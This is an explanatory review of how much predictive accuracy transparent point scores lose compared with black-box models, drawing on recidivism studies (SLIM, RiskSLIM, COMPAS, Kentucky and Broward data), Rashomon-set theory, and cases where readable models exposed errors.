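The table separates the three causes where the studies allow it.

| Simplification | Comparison | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black box to logistic regression | 2019 review, low risk of bias | None on average |
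| Fewer inputs | Cardiogenic shock, 51 to 6 | 0.04 |
| Fewer inputs | Intensive care, 40 to 10, in Boston | 0.045 |
| Fewer inputs | Intensive care, 40 to 10, in eICU | 0.020 |
| Decimal weights to whole numbers | Cardiogenic shock, same six inputs | None |
| Fewer inputs and whole numbers together | Seizures, 21 to 6 | 0.018 |
| Fewer inputs and whole numbers together | Sleep apnoea, 32 to at most 10 | 0.019 |

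In this evidence, transparent scores lose the most accuracy from dropping inputs, and the size of the loss depends on how many inputs are kept. In intensive care, going from 10 to 15 inputs closed at least half the gap in accuracy between the 10-input and 40-input scores, and Zhu and colleagues found little further gain beyond 30. A hospital that finds a short score too inaccurate can therefore try adding a few inputs before it gives up transparency.

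The ranking of the three causes is still tentative. Only the cardiogenic-shock study isolates how whole-number points affect accuracy in patients from another hospital, and it tested one score on one hospital's records. The figure for black-box models is an average over many diseases, while the others come from single tasks.

Careless rounding to whole numbers also makes a score less accurate, and the AUC does not measure all of the damage. In the seizure study, the rounded regression ranked patients as well as 2HELPS2B, but its calibration error was more than three times as large. A hospital that compared only the AUCs could have chosen a score whose stated risks were wrong by about nine percentage points.

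## How much accuracy do transparent scores lose in criminal justice?

In a study of prisoners from 15 American states, short point scores came within 0.01 of the best AUC for the most common kinds of rearrest. In court records from Kentucky, their AUC was about 0.04 lower than a black-box model's. Moving a model to a different place reduced its AUC by a similar amount, whether the model was simple or complex.

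### Prisoners released in 1994

Criminologists have long disagreed about whether complex models such as random forests predict reoffending better than logistic regression does. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) tested this on the largest public database on reoffending in the United States. The study used the records of 33,796 people who left prison in 1994 after sentences of at least a year. Each record had 48 yes-or-no inputs, such as "aged 18 to 24 at release" or "five or more previous arrests".

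The task was to predict six kinds of arrest within three years of release. SLIM could use at most eight inputs, with whole-number points from −10 to 10. The other eight methods had no such limit. All nine were trained on two-thirds of the prisoners and tested on the remaining third.

Zeng and colleagues built each method's ROC curve from 19 models, as in the sleep apnoea study, but varied the weights on the two kinds of error instead of a limit on false alarms. The weight on missing a future arrest ranged from a nineteenth of the weight on a false alarm to 19 times that weight. For the rarest crimes, the ratio went up to 399 to 1. Across six outcomes and nine methods, they trained 1,026 models. The table shows the test AUCs for five of the methods.

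| Arrest within three years for | Share of prisoners | SLIM | Lasso | Random forest | Boosted trees | Decision tree (CART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Drug offence | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
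| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

SLIM lost almost no AUC on the three common outcomes and about 0.02 on domestic and sexual violence. Its clear failure was in predicting murder and manslaughter, where its AUC fell from 0.73 in training to 0.62 on new prisoners. The published error rates imply that the test set included only 74 people arrested for these crimes. An AUC based on so few people has a standard error of about 0.035, so chance may explain part of the 0.08 gap between SLIM and boosted trees.

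The results for decision trees and random forests look worse than they should. At nearly every cost setting, the trees predicted that nobody would commit the rarest crimes, which gives an AUC of 0.50. But the share of a random forest's trees that vote "yes" for each prisoner can still be used to rank prisoners, even when the forest predicts "no" for all of them. The curve ignores these shares because it is drawn only from the final predictions at each cost setting.

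### One of the scores

This SLIM score predicts an arrest for any offence if the total is at least 2:

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +2 |
| Five or more previous arrests | +2 |
| Any previous arrest for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) | +1 |
| No previous arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A 45-year-old with six previous arrests has 1 point, or 2 if one of the arrests was for a misdemeanour. On the test prisoners, the score flagged 76.6% of those who had a new arrest and 44.5% of those who did not. Among 100 prisoners with the average rate of new arrests, it would flag 45 correctly and 18 wrongly. It would be right about 68 of the 100, compared with 59 for a rule that predicted a new arrest for everybody.

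Zeng and colleagues warn that people often misuse the AUC when comparing yes-or-no models. ROC curves can cross, so the model with the higher AUC may perform worse at the operating point an agency uses.

The warning applies to SLIM's AUC of 0.72, which comes from 19 different scores. The score above, used alone as a yes-or-no rule, has an AUC of only 0.66. A fairer figure for a single point score is the AUC of about 0.70 that RiskSLIM reached on two-thirds of the same prisoners, in the rearrest data described earlier. *Optimized Scoring Systems*, by Rudin and Ustun, includes one such score, in which each of five inputs adds or subtracts one point.

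Readers can find faults in the printed points, as they can with the sleep apnoea score. Zeng and colleagues print their drug score twice, with different points but the same error rates. A 27-year-old with previous arrests for property crime and violence has 6 points in one version and 8, the cut-off, in the other.

The domestic violence score oddly deducts 5 points for misconduct in prison. Misconduct is unlikely to reduce domestic violence, so the deduction may reflect differences in which kinds of misconduct and violence the 15 states recorded. A random forest could contain the same flaw without anyone noticing. The domestic violence score would also raise about 15 false alarms for every correct warning, despite SLIM's AUC of 0.76 for that crime.

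### What the yes-or-no inputs hid

The main comparison put the black-box models at a disadvantage because its yes-or-no inputs discard detail. "Five or more previous arrests" treats someone with five the same as someone with 30. When Zeng and colleagues used the original numbers instead, random forests and boosted trees both reached an AUC of 0.75 for any arrest. They did not rerun SLIM, so the gap between it and the best method may be 0.03 rather than 0.01.

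Most of that extra gap comes from the inputs, since the lasso also rose, to 0.74. Murder and manslaughter are again the exception. A support vector machine, another black-box method, reached 0.74 with the original numbers, 0.12 above SLIM.

When Zeng and colleagues limited the lasso to eight inputs, the same limit as SLIM, its AUC fell to 0.70 for any arrest and 0.71 for drug offences. SLIM matched or beat this shorter lasso model on all six outcomes, with an AUC up to 0.03 higher, even though the lasso could still use decimal weights.

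### COMPAS, lay people and a model with two inputs

COMPAS, the commercial tool mentioned earlier, is a black box because its formula is secret. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with much simpler alternatives on defendants from Broward County, Florida. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS, which has 137 inputs, was right 65.4% of the time. A logistic regression with seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time, and one that used only age and number of previous convictions did almost as well.

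Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online, with little or no expertise, to predict from short descriptions whether the defendants would reoffend. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time. Critics of risk tools took this as evidence that the tools add nothing to common sense, and several replies followed.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue from the same result that the algorithm was more accurate than individual people and as good as a group of 20. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak objects to relying on yes-or-no accuracy and compares the quality of the predicted probabilities.

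Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, ran new experiments with 645 people. Under conditions like those of the original study, people were 64% accurate, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%, close to the original results. But participants in the original study learned after each answer whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get, and nearly half of the defendants in its sample reoffended.

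People predicted much less accurately when both features were removed. A new arrest for a violent crime was recorded for 11% of the Broward defendants, and people who got no feedback predicted these arrests with 60% accuracy, compared with 89% for COMPAS and the regression. Predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time.

Ranking gives better evidence. In one state's data, 9% of people returned to prison. Lin and colleagues gave participants details of each person's work, drinking and other circumstances, but no feedback, and checked how many of those who returned were in the half ranked riskiest.

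| Ranked by | Share of those who returned to prison in the riskier half |
|---|---|
| Lay people | 58% |
| LSI-R, a widely used checklist | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 80% |

These replies support statistical prediction over human judgement, but not complex models over simple ones. In the table, a logistic regression performs best and a checklist comes second. COMPAS, with its extra inputs and secret formula, was not visibly more accurate than a prediction from two facts that any court already has. But COMPAS is only one commercial product, and a better black box might predict more accurately from the same records.

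### Kentucky and Broward County

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, trained such black boxes using 250,778 records from Kentucky and 1,954 from Broward County. They also tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published point score that judges in several states use when deciding whom to release before trial. The table gives AUCs for predicting any new offence within two years.

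| Method | Kentucky | Broward |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.751 | 0.664 |
| Logistic regression, squared penalty | 0.745 | 0.670 |
| PSA | 0.711 | 0.605 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.708 | 0.624 |
| COMPAS | Not available | 0.631 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models predict about as well as black boxes. This holds for the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. A judge can look at the curves but can't work out the total by hand, so the model is not a point score. RiskSLIM does produce point scores, and its AUC was lower than XGBoost's on all twelve Kentucky tasks, which covered six kinds of crime, each predicted over six months and over two years. The gap ranged from 0.027 to 0.069 and averaged 0.043.

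Wang and colleagues also write that RiskSLIM did as well as the best black-box models in Broward. In their results, it scored lower than those models on all twelve tasks there too, although the sample is small and some of the differences could be due to chance.

The Kentucky score is extremely short, which probably explains much of its loss. It uses only the number of previous arrests that led to a conviction, giving one point each for at least two, at least three and at least five. This allows only four totals, with predicted risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%, so many pairs of people must tie. A penalised regression with 28 yes-or-no terms, drawn from about 14 facts, reached 0.748. A point score with eight or ten facts might fall between the two, but Wang and colleagues did not try one.

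Decision trees did much better here than in the 1994 data, with an AUC of 0.746 in Kentucky. But they could be up to ten questions deep, and a tree that sorts people into as many as 1,024 groups is hard to call transparent.

Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this study and the one on the 1994 prisoners, and helped to invent SLIM and RiskSLIM, so results from other teams are valuable. Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) were less optimistic in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*. Using parole data from Georgia, they found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, and no model that was consistently best.

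### Using a score in another place

American courts often adopt a risk tool developed elsewhere. To see how much accuracy this loses, Wang and colleagues trained models in each of the two places and tested them in both, using only inputs found in both sets of records. The AUCs are again for predicting any new offence within two years.

| Method | Tested in Broward: trained there | Tested in Broward: trained in Kentucky | Tested in Kentucky: trained there | Tested in Kentucky: trained in Broward |
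|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

Every method lost between about 0.04 and 0.08 in AUC when models were moved between Broward and Kentucky. Simplicity did not prevent this loss, since RiskSLIM lost about 0.055 in each direction. But a simple score trained locally could still beat a complex model trained elsewhere. In Kentucky, the local RiskSLIM score had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.689 for the XGBoost model from Broward.

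Age is one likely reason. In Broward, people aged 18 to 29 had the highest risk of a new offence, while in Kentucky the risk peaked in the early to middle thirties. Almost all the RiskSLIM scores from Broward use age, but none from Kentucky do.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of place. The models were predicting different outcomes, because in Kentucky a new offence meant a charge that led to a conviction, while in Broward it meant any charge. The Broward models were also trained on less than a hundredth as many records. The PSA, which was developed on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, ranked Kentucky defendants as well as the local RiskSLIM score did. A score developed on a broad national sample may therefore work better in new places than one developed on data from a single county.

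### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these AUCs measure how well a model predicts what police and courts record. Someone who commits a crime undetected counts as a negative case, and an innocent person the police arrest counts as a positive one.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two equally large districts commit a new crime, but police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A score that gives one point for living in the first district has an AUC of 0.60 for arrests but 0.50 for crimes. A point score or a black box will look more accurate if it picks up such differences in policing, so a small gap in AUC between the two can't show which predicts crime better.

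Wang and colleagues chose convictions as the outcome in Kentucky partly for this reason. Using convictions excludes many baseless arrests, but it still misses undetected crimes and depends on how prosecutors work. Leaving out race doesn't solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues excluded it, but their other inputs still predicted a prisoner's race much better than guessing. Adding race barely changed the AUCs.

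The records are also old. The prisoners in the 1994 study left prison more than 30 years ago, and the Kentucky data end in 2018. Patterns of offending have shifted since. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that the average age of people arrested in New York State rose by two years between 1990 and 2010.

Finally, the methods may score alike because the records contain little information that helps predict reoffending. The best AUC for predicting any new offence within two or three years was 0.75 among the 1994 prisoners, 0.76 in Kentucky and 0.67 in Broward. The 1994 database has no information on jobs or family, and has usable entries on drug treatment for fewer than 14% of prisoners. Richer records can help, since the regressions of Lin and colleagues ranked people better when they used ten more facts about each person. These comparisons can't show whether a black box would gain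 more from such records than a point score would.

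## Why is the loss often small, and when is it large?

Losses as small as those in the seizure and rearrest studies are common when the outcome depends heavily on chance and the inputs are a short table of facts. Larger losses are likely when outcomes follow strict rules, when inputs matter mainly in combination, or when a score may use only a handful of inputs. Rudin (2025) goes further in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and argues that for most tables of data with noisy outcomes, accuracy and interpretability don't conflict at all. The essay is a belated reply to the statistician Leo Breiman, who thought the two usually conflict.

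### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecard

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called this problem the Occam dilemma. The evidence included a comparison of random forests with single decision trees grown by CART, a standard method that Breiman helped invent. The table shows the percentage of new cases that each method misclassified.

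| Prediction | Forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Printed letters | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 |

Breiman valued interpretability, and he graded decision trees A+ for it but only B for prediction. One judge who saw a tree that explained delays in Colorado's courts said it confirmed a suspicion about a slow district. But Breiman advised analysts to seek accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

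Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment that Rudin quotes. On one set of credit data, all of Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on the test sample. Adjusting for particular groups of borrowers did not help, and the scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Hoadley's evidence comes from one dataset at a company that sold scorecards, and a scorecard with 27 inputs is much longer than CHADS2.

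Rudin had a similar experience when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, whose readable weights let power engineers spot faults in the data. Fixing those faults and refining the problem made the predictions more accurate.

Rudin also argues that Breiman's table is unfair to trees. CART chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier ones, so an accurate tree may exist even when CART produces a poor one. This objection is sound, but we can't tell from the table how much of the gap a better search would have closed.

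The two also mean different things by "simple". Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an optimised tree or a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. In Kentucky, a model that adds up curves nearly matched the best black box, while the RiskSLIM score had an AUC about 0.04 lower on average. So Rudin's claim can be true of interpretable models in general but fail for a very short point score.

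Not everyone accepts the claim. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, still say that people often encounter the trade-off, but they say this to motivate their project, not as a test result.

### From many good models to a simple one

Rudin's main argument relies on an observation by Breiman. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and many of them usually produce models with almost the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He concluded that analysts shouldn't rely on any one model to determine which inputs matter, whereas Rudin concludes that one of the good models is probably simple.

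Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this into a theorem. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Call a model good if its loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest loss. The good models form the Rashomon set.
2. Measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ.
3. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ.
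4. Suppose that everything within δ of one good model is also good. The simple model near it must then be good too.
5. If the Rashomon set has room for several such regions that don't overlap, it contains at least that many simple models.

For example, suppose every good complex model has a point score whose predicted risks differ from the model's by at most 3 percentage points on average. If all models within 3 points of some good model are also good, at least one point score is good. But if this holds only within 1 point, there may be no good point score.

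The third step is the weakest for short scores. CHADS2 can assign only seven different risks, so scores like it cannot closely match many complex models. Allowing more inputs or a finer scale of points makes the assumption more plausible.

A second theorem instead assumes that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good and there are 500 simple models, the probability that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. The share of good models is also far smaller in practice. When they sampled decision trees up to seven questions deep, even a "large" Rashomon set contained only about one tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰, so random sampling could not explain why simple models do well.

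The experiments are more persuasive. Semenova and colleagues ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public datasets. Wherever the Rashomon set was large, the accuracies of all five methods were within about five percentage points of each other. For high-stakes decisions, that is still a large difference. The SLIM score for released prisoners was only about nine points more accurate than predicting a new arrest for everybody, so losing five points would remove more than half of its advantage.

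These results suggest an easy check before searching for a good point score. An analyst can run several standard methods, and if simple and complex ones perform alike, the search is more likely to succeed. Similar performance is only a hint, because the methods sometimes performed alike even when the measured Rashomon set was small.

### How noise makes models more alike

Outcomes are noisy when people with identical inputs have different outcomes. If two patients have the same CHADS2 answers, one may have a stroke and the other may not, and no model that uses only those answers can distinguish between them.

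A little arithmetic shows why this brings models closer together. Suppose chance reverses each person's outcome with probability ρ. A model's expected error rate then becomes

new error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × old error

If 30% of outcomes are reversed, a complex model's error rate rises from 5% to 32%, and a simple model's rises from 15% to 36%. The gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to four. When half the people are positive cases, the gap in AUC also shrinks, from 0.10 to 0.04, as values of 0.95 and 0.85 fall to 0.68 and 0.64.

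Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give a longer argument that also covers what analysts do in response:

1. Noise makes the measured error of each model more variable. In the example, the standard error of the complex model's error rate, measured on 500 people, rises from 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points.
2. Results on the training data therefore become a worse guide to results on new people.
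3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler good model is likely to exist.

Each step has some experimental support. As Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees and fewer trees for boosted models. On 12 datasets, reversing up to 25% of the outcomes increased the average number of near-optimal trees. The share of good models fell as trees became deeper and as linear models gained inputs.

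They concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Most of their results concern error counts. They don't yet know how to extend the argument to losses such as the exponential loss, where one badly misclassified outlier can determine which models qualify as good.

The third step also leaves out another response to overfitting, which is to average many models, as a random forest does, instead of choosing a simpler one. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which an average of many four-input logistic regressions was significantly more accurate than a single one. Noise is therefore a reason to average models as well as to simplify them, and analysts have to test in each case whether a simple model is as accurate as the average.

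Noise also depends on what people have recorded. Better records can reduce it, which would weaken one of the reasons to expect a small gap.

### Strict rules and combinations of inputs

In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) tested how much restricting a model reduces its accuracy. A falling rule list applies one rule after another, picking out the people at highest risk first. A falling tree also picks out the highest-risk people first, but it may branch, so it can apply different rules to different people. Babbar and colleagues found all the near-optimal models of each kind on 21 datasets and averaged their errors on new cases. They also tested ordinary sparse decision trees, which don't have to pick out high-risk people first. The table gives the percentage of errors on five of the datasets.

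| Prediction | Sparse trees | Falling trees | Falling rule lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, NIJ data | 30.4 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | 33.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| Income above $50,000 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 29.0 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Whether a car is acceptable | 14.1 | 14.1 | 37.6 |

On the two reoffending datasets, moving from trees to rule lists added at most about two percentage points of error. On the car data, whose outcomes follow fixed rules, it added more than 23. Noise doesn't guarantee a small loss, since rule lists also made many more errors than trees on the noisy income data. Falling trees made fewer errors than sparse trees on that dataset although they are more restricted, probably because the two methods penalise complexity differently. None of these models is a point score, so the table illustrates the argument but doesn't measure how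 much accuracy is lost by using whole-number points.

Point scores can lose a lot of accuracy when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose an outcome occurs if and only if a person has exactly one of two signs, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. If the signs are worth *a* and *b* points, the positive cases score *a* and *b*, and the negative cases score 0 and *a* + *b*. When *b* is above zero, the case scoring *b* correctly ranks above the one scoring 0, but the case scoring *a* wrongly ranks below the one scoring *a* + *b*. When *b* is below zero, both results reverse. The same holds for *a*, so the AUC is 0.5 for every choice of points, while a decision tree that asks about one sign and then the other predicts perfectly.

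An analyst who suspects such a pattern can add "exactly one of the two signs" as an input. This works for one known combination, but not for an image, where thousands of pixels matter mainly in relation to one another. Rudin agrees that neural networks dominate on images and text, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. The lack of noise is only part of the explanation. Death within a year is a noisy outcome even when the input is a scan, but a short list of points still can't be applied to the scan until people or software turn it into a few findings, as doctors do with EEG recordings for 2HELPS2B.

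### Tight limits and small samples

A score can also be too short. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* reports how many non-zero numbers, including the constant, a scoring system needs to keep most of the best score's advantage over always predicting the more common outcome. On COMPAS data with 27 inputs, a score needed at least 14 non-zero numbers to keep at least 99% of this advantage, and at least five to keep 80%.

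The solver proved these figures only for training samples of 500 people. The best score for such a sample partly fits chance patterns in it, so a shorter score may lose less on new defendants than on the sample. The model with only age and previous convictions almost matched COMPAS on defendants from the same county, which suggests the same.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a trade-off exists. If a model is right about 80 of 100 test cases, the standard error of its accuracy is 4 percentage points, so a real difference of 3 points between two models could easily go unnoticed. Many models will then look equally good because the data can't separate them, even if some would perform better in use.

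### Have tabular foundation models raised the ceiling?

Simple models have had an advantage on small samples because complex models tended to overfit them. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, may weaken this advantage. Each is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts the rest without further training.

*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces one of these models, states that deep learning methods can now match or beat boosted trees on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Medical results are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives these performance scores, where higher is better and 1 is perfect:

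| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.773 |
| Intensive care, eICU | 0.792 | 0.741 |

TabPFN v2 was slightly ahead on the three smaller datasets but clearly behind on both intensive-care datasets. Its lead of 0.015 on heart disease means little, because scores on that dataset varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between runs. The newer TabPFN-3 scored almost the same as v2 on diabetes and heart disease, at 0.842 and 0.901.

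*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), a review of tabular foundation models in healthcare, concludes that TabPFN v2's own paper made the model look better than later independent studies support. It cites evidence that v2 performs poorly when the available inputs change and has no built-in way to explain its predictions.

The best achievable AUC on small medical datasets may therefore have risen by a point or two, which would be enough to double some of the gaps in the clinical studies. No published test appears to have compared a tabular foundation model with an optimised point score on the same patients, so the size of the new gap is unknown.

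*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) tries to make these models easier to inspect by replacing the final layer with a weighted average of known outcomes. A doctor could then see which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction. On 55 datasets, the modified models performed about as well as existing ones. But a neural network still determines which patients count as similar, and nobody could work out the prediction by hand.

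### Proving that a simple model exists, and finding it

Even where the Rashomon argument holds, it doesn't show which inputs or points to use. When a point score does worse than a black box, the limits on the score may be too tight, or the search may have missed a better score within those limits.

When RiskSLIM's optimality gap reaches zero, it gives an optimality certificate, which proves that a poor search did not cause the loss on the training data. The analyst then has to allow more inputs, create better ones or accept the loss. Without the certificate, the search may have missed a better simple model, and giving up on one could be the mistake that Rudin attributes to Breiman.

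Recent methods extend such proofs from one model to the whole Rashomon set. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for linear models with few inputs by changing when the search discards a branch. Suppose the best loss is 0.500 and no model in a branch can have a loss below 0.505. An ordinary search drops the branch because it can't improve on the best model. A search for every set of inputs that achieves a loss within 2% of the best keeps the branch, because it might contain a model with a loss below 0.510. The resulting models have decimal weights, which an analyst would still have to convert into points.

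For decision trees, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that lists near-optimal trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any time and keep the best ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, which is orders of magnitude faster and regularly recovers almost all of the near-optimal trees. PRAXIS isn't guaranteed to find every one, so failing to find a suitable tree with it doesn't prove that none exists.

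Having many good models to choose from also creates a problem, because the choice between equally accurate scores can decide whether a particular defendant counts as high-risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes models that perform almost equally well as common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. Two yes-or-no predictions about the same person can differ only if one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 25% of people could disagree about as many as half of them.

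Very short scores leave less room to make that choice fairly. On the income data in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, scores with fewer than 20 non-zero numbers predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, even when the search gave up 20% of the best score's advantage to favour women as much as possible. Longer scores could remove or reverse the difference at the same level of accuracy.

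## How much loss of accuracy is acceptable in a high-stakes decision?

A loss of AUC is acceptable if the extra mistakes do less harm than people prevent by using a readable score to catch and correct other mistakes. Analysts can estimate the number of extra mistakes fairly easily, but hardly anyone has measured how many a readable score prevents. The choice therefore also depends on who would suffer from the mistakes, and on whether supporters of the readable score or of the more accurate model should have to prove their case.

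### From AUC to people

To turn an AUC into a number of people, an analyst has to assume a shape for the ROC curve. A common assumption is that the scores of positive cases and of negative cases follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.72 gives a distance of 0.824. A threshold that flags 20% of negative cases lies 0.842 above their centre. That is just above the centre of the positive cases, so it flags slightly under half of them, 49.3%. With an AUC of 0.73, the distance is 0.867 and the same false positive rate detects 51.0%. The better model therefore detects 17 more of every 1,000 positive cases.

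SLIM and boosted trees had these two AUCs for predicting any new arrest among prisoners released in 1994. Since 59% of them were arrested again, the gap amounts to about 10 in every 1,000 people released.

The user of a weaker model can lower the threshold to detect as many positive cases as a stronger model would, but this causes more false alarms. The table shows the loss both as missed cases and as extra false alarms, starting from a false positive rate of 20%.

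| Comparison | AUCs | Positive cases detected | Extra misses per 1,000 positives | Or extra false alarms per 1,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests: SLIM and boosted trees | 0.72 and 0.73 | 49.3% and 51.0% | 17 | 12 |
| A gap of 0.04, about the Kentucky average | 0.72 and 0.76 | 49.3% and 56.2% | 69 | 52 |
| Seizures: 2HELPS2B and the 21-input regression | 0.819 and 0.837 | 67.3% and 70.8% | 35 | 29 |

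Whether these numbers are tolerable depends on how much harm each mistake does. A hospital with spare EEG equipment might accept monitoring 29 more patients in every 1,000 who turn out to have no seizure, to get a score that doctors can memorise. A parole board that raises 12 more false alarms may keep 12 people in prison who would not have been arrested again. Net benefit expresses such judgements as a single figure.

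The bell-curve assumption can hide large differences in detection. The narrow and broad stroke tests described earlier both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 20% they detect 64% and 45% of positive cases, a difference of 194 in every 1,000. The figure of 17 is also a net result. The better model might catch 60 people whom the simple score misses, but miss 43 whom the simple score catches.

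Moving the cut-off can affect many more people than a small gap in AUC can. Rudin's *Scoring Systems* reproduces a 2013 report by Pennsylvania's sentencing commission on a point score with totals from 0 to 14. If only totals of 0 and 1 counted as low risk, the score would wrongly predict a new arrest for 710 people for each person it wrongly cleared. If totals up to 7 counted, the two errors would be equally common, but 35% of the low-risk group would be arrested again. The commission estimated that the stricter definition would move 14 offenders from incarceration to probation, and the looser one 1,052.

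### What transparency buys

In 2016 New York's parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he found an error in one of the inputs. Because the weights are secret, he couldn't show how the error had affected his score, and nobody corrected it. He returned to the board the next year with the same faulty score and won parole. If the score had been a published point score, he could have worked out the correct total in a minute.

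Rudin and Ustun write that the board turned Rodríguez down because of the miscalculated score. They may be right, but the secrecy that stopped him from proving it also stops anyone else from checking. They add that secrecy benefits the company selling the model, which never has to justify a prediction. The New York board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised it in an article summarised by Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

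A readable score helps only if somebody checks it. In July 2017, a San Francisco judge released a man facing firearms charges, partly on the basis of a nine-question form. ABC7 News reports that one answer was wrong because the form omitted a sentence he had already served. The mistake was easy to find, but nobody found it in time, although the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all seen the result. Five days later, the man took part in a fatal shooting, for which the San Francisco District Attorney later announced a sentence of life without parole. The agency that filled in the form told the judges that it would not have recommended release if the answer had been right.

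Transparency can also expose faults in a model with a good AUC. In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, but the project chose logistic regression. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Under the bell-curve assumption, the network would have detected 173 more of every 1,000 deaths at a false positive rate of 20%.

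The reason came from a third method, which produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have deprived them of that care. Testing the model on more patients from the same records could not reveal the danger, because those with asthma had also received intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate.

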